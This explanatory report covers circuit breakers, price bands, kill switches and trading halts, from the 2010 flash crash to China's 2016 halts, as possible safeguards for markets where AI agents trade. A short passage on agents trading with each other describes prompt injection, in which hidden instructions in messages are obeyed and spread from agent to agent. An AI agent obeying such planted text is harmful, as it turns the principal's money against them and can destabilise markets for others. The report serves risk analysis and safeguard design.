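# Circuit breakers, kill switches and trading halts as models for safeguards in markets of AI agents

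## How trading is stopped, and where AI agents now trade

In financial markets, a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or stops trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a threshold. American stock exchanges adopted a market-wide version after the crash of October 1987. Exchanges, brokers and blockchains have since added many related safeguards, most of them after a costly failure. These include checks that block a faulty order before it leaves a firm, switches that cut off a single trader, and procedures for cancelling trades after they are made.

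Engineers designed circuit breakers, kill switches and trading halts largely for people and for programs that follow fixed instructions. Companies have now begun to let AI agents handle money. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans, acts through tools and reacts to results with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation whose money it spends. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes a trading agent as working in a loop in which it takes in prices and text, stores past episodes, reasons about a decision, places an order and carries the result into the next round. How far the older safeguards would protect a market full of such agents depends on how each safeguard works and on where the agents trade.

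### Orders, market makers and liquidity

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the waiting offers to buy and sell one security, ranked by price. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book until someone trades against it or the sender withdraws it. A market order has no price limit, so the exchange executes it immediately against the best-priced waiting orders, then against worse ones as those run out.

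Suppose that buyers are waiting for 300 shares at $19.99, 500 at $19.98 and 1,000 at $19.95. A market order to sell 1,500 shares uses up the first two groups and part of the last, and the seller gets about $19.97 a share on average. Now suppose that most of those buyers leave, and the remaining bids are for 300 shares at $19.90, 200 at $19.00 and 1,000 at $12.00. The same order brings in $14.51 a share on average, and the last trade takes place at $12.00. The company is worth the same in both cases, but the second market has less liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. A limit order at $19.50 would have avoided the sales at $19.00 and $12.00, but left 1,200 shares unsold.

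Much of the liquidity in a busy market comes from market makers, firms that post offers both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices. They lose money when they trade with someone who knows more than they do. If a price starts to fall fast, a market maker often cannot tell whether the seller has real news or a broken program, so its safest course is to quote worse prices, offer smaller amounts or cancel its orders. This has little effect when one firm does it, but when many do it within the same few seconds, the order book empties just as the selling arrives.

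The fall can then cause more selling. Some investors leave stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, and lenders sell a borrower's holdings when these no longer cover the loan. American share prices collapsed and recovered in roughly this way within minutes on 6 May 2010, in what traders call the flash crash. Stopping trade for a while gives buyers time to work out what is happening and come back, though they may not. Traders who see a halt coming may also hurry to sell before it starts, which drives the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

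### When a safeguard acts

The earliest safeguard is a pre-trade control, a check that can block an order or payment before it is sent, for instance because it exceeds what the customer can pay for. It may be a hard limit, which blocks the action, or a soft limit, which warns and lets a person override it. Most of the equivalents for AI agents are familiar from company expense accounts. A spending cap sets a ceiling per transaction or per period, and a confirmation threshold sets the amount or type of transaction above which a person must approve. A mandate is a signed digital record of what the principal has authorised the agent to buy. Because agents are software, they also need a rate limit, which caps the number of actions in a given time. These controls are cheap to run because they don't require any view of the wider market, but this also means they can't detect the combined effect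 of many orders, so ten thousand small orders can each pass the check and together exhaust the order book.

Exchanges monitor prices to limit the effects of many traders acting at once. A price band sets moving upper and lower limits on the price at which a security may trade, and a trading pause briefly stops trading in one security. Both depend on a reference price that the exchange can compute from a steady stream of trades in identical things. Markets for second-hand furniture or custom programming work have no such price because each item or job is different.

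A market-wide halt stops trading in all securities at once, typically after a stock index has fallen by a set percentage. Because an index averages over many companies, one company's shares can collapse without triggering the halt. Blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, have a rough counterpart called a pause function. Programs stored on a blockchain, known as contracts, can hold money and trade automatically, and a pause function is code in a contract that lets a named party suspend some or all of the contract's operations. A person usually decides when to use it, so how quickly the contract is paused depends on whether someone is available to act.

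When the trouble comes from one participant, a kill switch can cancel that participant's open orders and prevent new ones. Someone must first identify the participant, and the switch can leave a firm with only one of two trades that were meant to balance each other. It is uncertain how many firms could stop an AI model in this way, but one survey is discouraging. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The figure covers AI models at banks, and trading agents can be only some of these.

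The remaining safeguards act after the trade. In a trade cancellation, an exchange voids completed trades. A rollback goes further and restores accounts or records to their state before a whole set of transactions. On a blockchain, this may require a fork, a change to the chain's rules or history that the people running its computers must choose to adopt. By this stage, people have far more information about what went wrong than any automatic rule could have used at the time. But other traders have already acted on the prices they saw, and voiding a trade may move the loss onto someone who made no mistake.

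With AI agents there is the further matter of whether a control sits inside or outside the language model. An instruction to the model to stop trading after a 5% loss works only if the model follows it, and only once the model has finished producing its answer. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the 15 had published code, and in none of the seven did that code enforce a loss limit or position limit outside the model. The finding is less damning than it may sound, because none of the seven releases could place a real order either. A firm that put one to work would have to write that part itself and could add the limits there. It does suggest that, for the time being, the dependable controls will be those that brokers and platforms supply. (A platform is the operator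 of the place where agents meet and transact, such as an exchange, a shop or an agent marketplace.)

### Agents that trade through a broker

In the most familiar setting, an agent sends orders through a broker to an ordinary exchange. Its orders join the same order book as everyone else's, and the exchange's price bands and halts apply to them too.

On 27 May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its systems, at first to trade shares only. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving agents access to outside data and services. Each agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money that the customer has moved there. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent by tapping a button. This button comes close to a kill switch, but Robinhood promises only that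 it will disconnect the agent and does not mention orders that are already open. In the same announcement, Robinhood warns that agents' strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time" and states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers bring.

According to The Information, Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. The company had 27.7 million customers at the time. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the company's count had passed 150,000 by late September. That was more than double the July figure, but still only about half of one per cent of customers.

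On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood held $396 billion for its customers at the end of September, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*, so agents managed less than a tenth of one per cent of it. Spread over 150,000 accounts, $250 million comes to roughly $1,700 each, or less if the number of accounts had grown by then. That much money, spread over many large companies, should barely affect their share prices. It could have more effect on thinly traded shares, and Wang and Saxena worry that an attacker who took over even a small part of these accounts could use them to disturb such shares.

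A widely repeated figure for AI agents' activity on Robinhood may count queries rather than trades. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" there nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) gave the same figure as tool queries, which can be mere requests for a price or an account balance. Thirty million a day is about 200 per account, which is believable for software that keeps checking the market but hard to believe as a count of trades in accounts holding a couple of thousand dollars. The difference also matters for rate limits, which protect the broker's computers if they cap queries and the market if they cap orders.

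Until the end of September, a customer needed some technical skill to connect an agent to Robinhood. The company then put agents inside its own app and opened them to all of its roughly 29 million customers, Roberts reported. A customer can type a plain instruction to buy $200 of a company's stock, or set up what Robinhood calls a Loop, which checks the market on a schedule, overnight if the customer wishes, and trades when set conditions hold. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and can require it to seek approval before each transaction, but someone who wants a strategy to run while they sleep has an obvious reason to leave the approval step off.

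In the demonstration that Roberts saw, the customer picked one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and Robinhood was offering the cheapest free until the end of the year. An app marketplace sells the agents research from 11 outside providers, according to TradingPedia. Many agents will therefore probably run on the same model and read the same feeds. Wang and Saxena see this as the main danger, because one piece of news can reach many agents at once and draw the same response from all of them. Conventional trading firms also copy each other, but they do not usually rely on the same two suppliers to make their decisions.

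Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that, like Robinhood, let customers connect their own agents, and expects the three to offer simpler built-in versions soon.

### Agents that buy from merchants

Agents can also shop, paying a merchant by card or from a digital wallet, usually at the merchant's posted price. Robinhood launched such a product on the same day as its trading accounts. The customer links the agent to a virtual credit card with its own number, sets a spending limit, decides whether to approve each purchase by hand, and can delete the card at any time. In the announcement's examples, an agent buys a pair of shoes when the price drops below $300, or a dog toy for no more than $30. By late 2026 such products were on general sale, and Robinhood's was open to existing holders of its Gold credit card.

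This setting has no order book and usually no shared price that could crash, so price bands have nothing to measure. The risks are that the agent buys the wrong thing, buys it repeatedly, or follows instructions on a fraudulent web page. The safeguards are spending caps and approvals before a purchase, and refunds afterwards. According to Robinhood's announcement, if a payment looks wrong, its staff can also compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

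### Agents that deal with other agents

In the remaining setting, both buyer and seller are software agents. They may negotiate over goods or services on a company's marketplace, or trade through contracts on a blockchain, where any program that holds the key to an account can take part. Often no broker checks orders against a customer's balance or identifies whom each agent acts for. One principal can run many agents under many addresses, so cutting off one agent may achieve little.

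It is harder to measure how much AI agents trade with each other on blockchain venues, though the venues themselves are large. Robinhood opened its own blockchain on 1 July 2026, and Tenev told investors in October that more than $100 billion of trade had since passed through its decentralised exchanges, which are contracts that carry out trades without a company in the middle. According to 金融界, daily volume in one product, a kind of futures contract with no expiry date, had recently passed $1 billion. These totals combine trades by people, conventional trading programs and any AI agents, so they show that venues where agents could trade with each other at scale already exist, but not how many agents do so.

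Trading between agents that read each other's messages carries a risthat share trading on an exchange does not. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection, and an agent that obeys may pass the instructions on. Wang and Saxena calculate from published success rates that one compromised agent is enough to start an outbreak when ten agents read the same channel, even with the most resistant of the leading models in the test they draw on. Nobody has observed this in a live market. If the calculation is roughly right, a platform would sometimes need to stop messages as well as trades.

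### Whether AI agents have caused a crash

The case for expecting AI agents to cause a crash rests so far on simulation, analogy and official concern. Wang and Saxena produced a crash in a simulated market. They introduce the problem with two real crashes that predate today's language models, the flash crash of 2010 and the fall of Emulex in 2000, when a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the company's value in 16 minutes. Roberts says agents might confer and move into or out of an asset together, but calls this hypothetical.

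Officials have used similar language. In mid-2026, Wang and Saxena report, the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and in June Democrats on the US House financial services committee sent the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, 13 questions about possible herding and correlated decisions among AI trading agents.

A crash caused by AI agents may still have happened without being identified. A small digital token can lose most of its value in an afternoon without any authority investigating, and to outsiders an AI agent's orders look much like those of any other program. Claims of a crash caused by agents therefore need confirmation from an exchange, a regulator or someone else with access to the trading records. Academic studies cannot settle the question either. Of the studies that Xia and colleagues surveyed,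 80 tested an agent's trading decisions in some form, and many such tests replay past prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. An agent that appears safe in that kind of test can still help empty an order book when thousands of similar agents trade at the same time.

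## The crash of 6 May 2010 and price bands on single stocks

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell to between 9% and 10% below its previous close. It regained more than half of the loss within about a quarter of an hour and ended the day down 3.20%, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some shares in large, healthy companies traded for a penny before the market closed, which the day's closing prices did not reflect.

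The price bands that American exchanges use today grew out of the crash of 6 May 2010, and much of their design makes sense only if one knows what went wrong. The official reconstruction of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

### A program that sold faster as the market got worse

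The crash began in a Chicago futures market that trades the E-mini, a contract tied to the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The contract's holder gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already falling over fears about European government debt, the asset manager Waddell & Reed started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect its funds against a further fall in shares.

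According to the CFTC and SEC, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the preceding minute, regardless of price or time. This is a reasonable way to sell in a calm market, where heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But on 6 May much of the volume came from fast trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth. The 9% target was a kind of rate limit, but it let the program sell faster as volume rose and conditions got worse.

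*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, describes how the buyers disappeared. In the morning, bids in the E-mini order book totaled about 100,000 contracts. The total fell to less than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. About four minutes later, roughly 1,000 were left, and the price had dropped by more than 5%. Yet for most of the afternoon the bids closest to the current price held steady, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer stayed narrow even as prices fell fast. A trader who watched only the nearest quotes had little warning, and an automatic safeguard that measured liquidity by volume or by that gap would have given little warning either.

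After 2:45 p.m., when the futures price was already recovering, the stock market had its own shortage of buyers. Market makers told investigators that the rapid price moves had pushed them to their internal risk limits, and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or data errors. Many cut back or stopped trading. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, went from 23% down to 36% down in one minute, although Berman estimated that about $25 million of buying would have held the price. Within another five minutes, the shares had risen by more than 25%.

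The penny trades came from stub quotes. Market makers had to quote prices continuously, and some did so with placeholder bids so low that they never expected them to be filled. Once the real bids were gone, market orders to sell traded against these placeholders. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those moments earlier. According to the SEC, exchanges later cancelled trades that far from earlier prices in 286 securities.

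### Five seconds in Chicago

The futures price stopped falling and began to rise at 2:45:28 p.m., when the exchange's systems halted trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, described the sales before the halt to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. Several firms sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second, and the price fell by 12.75 points. A stop-loss order for 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price down to 1,060.25, which set off more stop-loss orders down to 1,059. These set off another order for 150 contracts, which took the price to 1,056. More stop-loss orders were set at lower prices.

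The exchange had a rule for this kind of chain, called Stop Price Logic. If stop-loss orders would move the price more than a fixed distance (6 points for the E-mini, or about 0.5 per cent), the system stopped matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still change and cancel orders during the pause and enter new ones, except market orders. Bids could therefore collect while nobody could sell into an empty book. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose more than 40 points to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

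Duffy credited the pause with the recovery, though he had an obvious interest in doing so. The CFTC and SEC had no such interest, and they also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. Waddell & Reed sold about half of its contracts after 2:45 p.m., so the price recovered while the big seller was still selling, which also counts in the pause's favour.

Still, this was one event, and buyers may have been about to return anyway. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had no such pause, and its price began to recover at about the same moment, though it may have followed the futures. The episode makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a very short automatic stop can break a chain of forced sales. It is also unclear whether five seconds would be enough in a market of AI agents. Conventional trading programs can post a new bid within milliseconds,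 but an agent built on a language model may still be generating its answer when trading resumes.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in a share once its price had moved too far, but it applied only on that exchange. Duffy argued that orders then went to other venues where there were few buyers. The market makers whom SEC staff interviewed said that the rule had not stopped them from trading. Both accounts may be right, because a large firm chooses where to send its orders, while most customers leave that to a broker's software. The market-wide halt was not triggered, because the Dow fell by slightly less than 10% and, at that hour, only a 20% fall would have triggered it.

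### The argument over who was to blame

Waddell & Reed objected to the attention its order received. Its statement, carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, noted that 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and said the market would normally absorb that many easily. But the order took only 19 minutes to execute, so a day's volume is the wrong comparison. By the exchange's count, the order was nearly 5% of the roughly 1.6 million contracts traded between 2 and 3 p.m. It was also five times the size of all the bids left in the book at 2:40 p.m.

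The evidence that the order contributed to the crash is not conclusive, however. Berman acknowledged that the program's individual sales did not line up with all of the price moves. The investigators claimed that the order changed how other traders behaved over the following minutes, which is believable but much harder to show.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude in *The Flash Crash*, from the exchange's records of individual traders, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, though many people blamed them. These firms' programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. Sixteen such accounts did almost a third of the day's E-mini trading but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They bought at first, then competed with the original seller to sell what they had bought, which probably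 made the fall steeper. Berman found much the same in shares, where 17 firms became net sellers before 2:45 p.m. and traded far less afterwards.

This argument matters less for the design of safeguards than one might expect, because a rule triggered by price works the same way whoever is selling.

### The single-stock breakers of June 2010

Within weeks the exchanges started a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks, which paused trading in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% or more within five minutes. They later extended the trial to the Russell 1000, a list of about a thousand of the largest American companies, and to some exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's. Berman explained the reasoning by comparing the market to a stadium, where everyone can see the game if all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand. On 6 May many firms had stopped trading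 at different times and by different rules. By October 2010 the new breakers had paused about a dozen stocks, and Berman judged the trial a success.

The weakness of these breakers was that they reacted to trades that had already happened. If someone mistyped an order and a few shares traded 10% below the market, that trade could trigger the breaker and halt trading in a stock with nothing wrong with it. The bad trade would also stand until an exchange cancelled it. The industry soon settled on a scheme that prevents such trades.

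### Limit Up-Limit Down

The exchanges filed that scheme, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), with the SEC in April 2011 and began operating it two years later. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the body of exchanges that runs the scheme, gives the rules for normal trading hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

The price bands for each stock are based on a reference price, which is the average price of eligible trades over the preceding five minutes. Two data processors, which collect quotes and trades from all the venues, recalculate the average as trading goes on. To keep the bands from changing constantly, they update the reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the current reference price has been in effect for at least 30 seconds. The bands lie a percentage above and below the reference price, rounded to the nearest cent.

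| Previous closing price | Large companies and actively traded funds (Tier 1) | Other shares and funds (Tier 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

Tier 1 covers the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000. It also covers funds that trade more than $2 million a day, except leveraged funds, which use borrowing or similar means to multiply an index's moves. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the band percentages double for all of Tier 1 and for Tier 2 shares priced at $3.00 or less.

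A large company's share with a reference price of $50 has price bands at $47.50 and $52.50. Suppose a big market order to sell uses up every bid down to $47.50, and the next bid is at $46.00. In May 2010 the order would have traded at $46.00 and then at even lower prices. Now the bands prevent any trade below $47.50. If the unsold shares are then offered at $47.50, the best offer equals the lower band and the share enters a limit state. Anyone who thinks the share is cheap can still buy it at that price.

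If buyers take the shares on offer or the seller withdraws them within 15 seconds, ordinary trading continues. Otherwise the exchange on which the company is listed declares a five-minute trading pause that applies to all venues. The listing exchange then reopens trading in the share with an auction, in which it gathers orders and looks for a single price at which it can match them. If it can't find one within the permitted range, it extends the auction and widens the range step by step. Other venues may not resume trading until the auction is over.

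Suppose instead that the price drifts down. When the five-minute average reaches $49.60, the reference price stays at $50, because the difference is only 0.8%. When the average reaches $49.40, the difference is 1.2%, so the reference price becomes $49.40 and the bands move to $46.93 and $51.87.

Because the bands follow the price, they limit how fast it moves but not how far. If trades come evenly and a share falls by 1% a minute, the five-minute average lags about 2.5% behind the price. The reference price lags a little more, but not enough for the share to hit a 5% band. After half an hour the share has lost a quarter of its value without a pause. At 2% a minute it would hit the band within a few minutes. This is mostly deliberate, since a share should be able to fall when the company announces dreadful results. But it means the bands are best suited to sudden gaps in the order book. Procter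 & Gamble's shares would have hit them early in their 2010 plunge, whereas the broad index fund, which fell about 5% in five minutes, might not have hit them at all.

A few kinds of trade may still take place outside the bands. As FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan* sets out, these are trades that do not update the published last price and that are exempt from the rule protecting better prices on other venues. (FINRA is the American brokers' self-regulatory body.)

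### What the evaluations found

The plan ran as a trial for six years before the SEC made it permanent. The approval order (SEC, 2019) drew on studies by SEC economists and by the exchanges. One study by the SEC economists found, using some methods, that there was less of the extreme price movement that soon reverses with the bands than with the single-stock breakers. The exchanges found fewer days on which a stock had six or more trades cancelled. Both groups found that over 90% of limit states ended in less than five seconds.

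That last figure may mean that the bands gave buyers a moment to step in, or that many of these gaps would have closed on their own, with a few bad trades in the meantime. Either way, few limit states stop trading for long.

However, another study by the SEC's economists found more pauses and cancelled trades among Tier 2 securities than under the earlier breakers. The SEC suspected faulty reference prices. Some shares open without a trade, and until a rule change approved in 2016, the system gave them inaccurate reference prices, which set off pauses at the wrong prices. The number of pauses dropped significantly after the change. This supports the SEC's explanation, although it does not show that faulty reference prices caused the whole increase.

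The bands also caused pauses. In the plan's first years, they were twice as wide between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m. to allow for the busy opening. When they narrowed at 9:45, quotes that had been acceptable a second earlier were at or beyond the limit. According to a brokers' association, over 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. The exchanges proposed to keep the bands narrow from the opening. They calculated from past data that limit states and pauses at the opening could quadruple for shares, but they expected traders to adjust their quotes. The SEC approved the change without proof that traders would do so, and asked for a later analysis.

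The requirement to wait for the reopening auction was also too recent to judge when the SEC approved the plan. It dates from November 2017, after shares had paused repeatedly on 24 August 2015, and the exchanges had not yet published data on how well the new auctions worked. Overall, the SEC's order makes a fair case that the bands improved on the breakers they replaced, but it relies heavily on comparisons between different years and on analysis by the exchanges that run the system.

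The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, of which about 11% led to pauses. There were 10,763 pauses, around 43 per trading day and 22% more than in 2024. About 65% of them were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, while the thousand or so large companies in Tier 1 together had fewer than one a day. Most pauses therefore occur in smaller companies' shares, which AI agents could most easily disturb. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment.

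### Wider bands at night

Until 2026 the bands applied only in normal trading hours. Several exchanges now plan to trade through the night, and on 5 August 2026 the SEC approved temporary rules for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges expect to start both the overnight trading and the bands on 6 December 2026, but according to their filing with the SEC, the trading could begin without the bands.

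The night bands stay fixed after the listing exchange sets them each evening. It uses two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., so that the bands can reflect news released after the close. The lower band is 20% below the lower of these prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If the $50 share closes at $50 and last trades at $52, it may trade overnight anywhere between $40.00 and $62.40. The bands are even wider, relative to price, for low-priced shares, because for any share that closes at $1 or more each band must be at least $3 from its reference price. A $5 share can trade between $2 and $8.

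When a share reaches a night band, it cannot trade at prices beyond the band, but trading does not pause automatically. The listing exchange can decide to halt the share, which then stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. The SEC reasoned that trading could then resume when there was more liquidity. It also noted that the private venues that already trade overnight use similar 20% bands.

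Overnight, when the fewest people and firms are trading, a price can thus move much further than in the daytime before anything stops it. For agents that trade on a schedule overnight, as Robinhood's can, a limit order or a spending cap will often give tighter protection.

### What price bands take for granted

Price bands depend on frequent trades in identical things, and even stocks do not always trade frequently. If a share does not open or trade in the first five minutes of the day, the price of the first eligible trade after 9:35 a.m. becomes its reference price, so a single buyer and seller determine its bands.

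The five-minute average also gives small trades the same weight as large ones, so someone who controlled accounts on both sides of the trades could in principle move it with many small ones. American law forbids such sham trading, and brokers know whose account an order comes from. On a blockchain, where often nobody checks who is behind an order, a price band would need a reference price that costs more to manipulate.

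Price bands also require public prices. Two processors can publish bands for the whole American stock market because every venue reports its quotes and trades to them. When two agents negotiate in private, there may be no quote to compare with a band, and the agreed price may be published late or never.

Finally, all the venues have to stop together. American exchanges do so because an SEC rule requires them to follow the plan, and the overnight rules extend the duty to every venue that trades listed shares at those hours. An AI agent that trades through an American broker gets this protection without its principal doing anything. If an agent marketplace or blockchain exchange paused by itself, trading would continue elsewhere, as it did when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in May 2010.

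## Halting the whole market: China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

Price bands act on one security at a time. American exchanges have a separate rule that halts the whole market, for days when almost every share falls together. China introduced a similar rule at the start of 2016 and dropped it on the fourth day, after two halts that seemed to speed up the selling. The United States halted its market four times in March 2020, and the fall did not reach the next threshold on any of those days.

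### From 1987 to the present thresholds

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that the disorder had stopped some trading anyway, and that it would be better for exchanges to agree on halts in advance. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a committee of American exchanges with advisers from trading firms, describes the rules that followed. From 1988, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12% at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 points (about 19%).

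A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by 27 October 350 points was only 4.54% of the Dow. The index fell that far at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which at that hour closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, so the first drop was hardly an emergency. Many in the industry also suspected that the second threshold had added to the selling, because it was so close to the first and would end the day's trading.

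The exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. Those were too high to stop the crash of 6 May 2010, and the present ones took effect in 2013. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that they are based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, but the same fall later in the day does not. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

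### China, 4 and 7 January 2016

China's circuit-breaker rule took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, rose or fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move stopped trading until the next day. These thresholds were close to the falls in the Dow that had halted US trading on 27 October 1997, about 4.5% and 7.2%.

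For most of that first morning, the CSI 300 was down about 4%. The fall reached 5% at 1:13 p.m., according to 徐's newspaper report *A股熔断 三大信号牵动后市* (2016). Trading resumed at 1:28, and the fall reached 7% at 1:33, according to the official notice reproduced in HKEX's *關於實施指數熔斷的公告* (2016). Other accounts put the 7% fall six or seven minutes after trading resumed. One broker's head of sales trading said investors had "rushed to the door", according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

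The next morning the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) defended the rule. In a statement reprinted in 科技日报's *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), its spokesman said that the halt had helped somewhat to calm investors and that the market needed time to adapt to a new system.

On 7 January the index opened 1.7% lower, and trading stopped at about 9:42 a.m. when the loss reached 5%, as 唐 (2016) reported. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within two minutes the index was down 7%. The exchange's computers took some seconds to calculate the index and stop trading, so the index had actually fallen 5.38% at the first halt and 7.21% at the second. The market had been open for about 15 minutes in all. That evening the CSRC suspended the rule. Its spokesman denied that the halts were the main cause of the slump but said that their "negative effect" had "outweighed" the positive, according to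 Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

He may have been right about the main cause. Investors had reasons to sell whatever the rules on trading halts. A temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January, the currency was weakening, and manufacturing figures had been worse than expected.

The trading figures for 4 January are also weaker evidence of a rush to sell than they seem. UBS Securities calculated that the last six minutes, about 4% of the day's trading time, produced 11% of the turnover in CSI 300 shares, and concluded that fear of the second halt had made sellers hurry, according to 鉅亨網 (2016). But those six minutes followed 15 in which nobody could trade. Spread over all 21 minutes, the turnover was about a fifth below the average pace earlier in the day, so the halt may merely have delayed people's orders. The fall in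 price is stronger evidence of a rush. The index had taken more than two hours of trading to fall 5%, and after the halt it lost another two percentage points almost at once.

### The United States in March 2020

The U.S. halts came as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19. The times and prices below come from the MWCB Working Group, and the percentages show declines from the previous close.

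| Day | S&P 500 down 7% | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

On the first three days most of the bad news had arrived overnight, so the index dropped as soon as trading began. On 16 March the halt came about a second after the open, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. Prices did not always rise after a halt. On 9 March the S&P 500 narrowed its loss to 5.5% before falling again, while on 18 March it kept falling for a while and then rallied towards the close.

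The halts applied to all of the more than 9,000 listed securities, but did not take effect in every market at the same moment. Staff at the Chicago futures exchange had to stop trading by hand after they heard of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and across the four days about 4,400 contracts were traded before the exchange stopped trading. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in too late. All the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

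Much of the difference between the two markets may come from the gap between their thresholds, rather than from American investors staying calm while Chinese investors panicked. China's second threshold was two percentage points beyond the first, while the American one is six points beyond. If the second American threshold had been 9%, the S&P 500 would have crossed it on three of the four days with exactly the same trading.

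China's thresholds were also low for such a volatile market. Under the new rule, trading would have stopped 20 times in the summer of 2015, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021.

In China, the market fell to the second threshold within minutes of reopening on both days. But arithmetic does not explain that speed, and many people who traded there thought the threshold itself caused it.

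### Why traders might race towards a halt

Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day. If it sells now, it must accept lower bids, at an extra cost *c*. If it waits, a halt may come first, with probability *p*, and missing its chance to sell would cost it *L*. The fund is better off selling now whenever *c* is less than *p* × *L*.

Suppose a fund that needs to sell shares would lose 0.5% by selling in a hurry and 3% if a halt made it miss the day's trading. If the fund puts the chance of a halt, *p*, at 10%, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3%, so it waits. At 20%, the expected cost is 0.6%, so it sells. Its sale pushes the price down, which raises *p* for everyone else, and some of them sell too. Buyers have reason to hold back because a halt could stop them from reselling. This feedback is called the magnet effect. Xu reported that some Chinese funds were in roughly this position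 on 4 January because they had to sell shares to meet withdrawals.

*L* depends on how long the halt lasts. A fund that cannot sell for 15 minutes can usually sell afterwards, but one that cannot sell for the rest of the day may have to default on a payment. The magnet effect should therefore be weak near the American 7% and 13% thresholds, and strong near China's 7% threshold and the American 20% threshold. Nobody has been able to test the prediction for the American 20% threshold, because the S&P 500 has not yet fallen that far in a day under the present rule.

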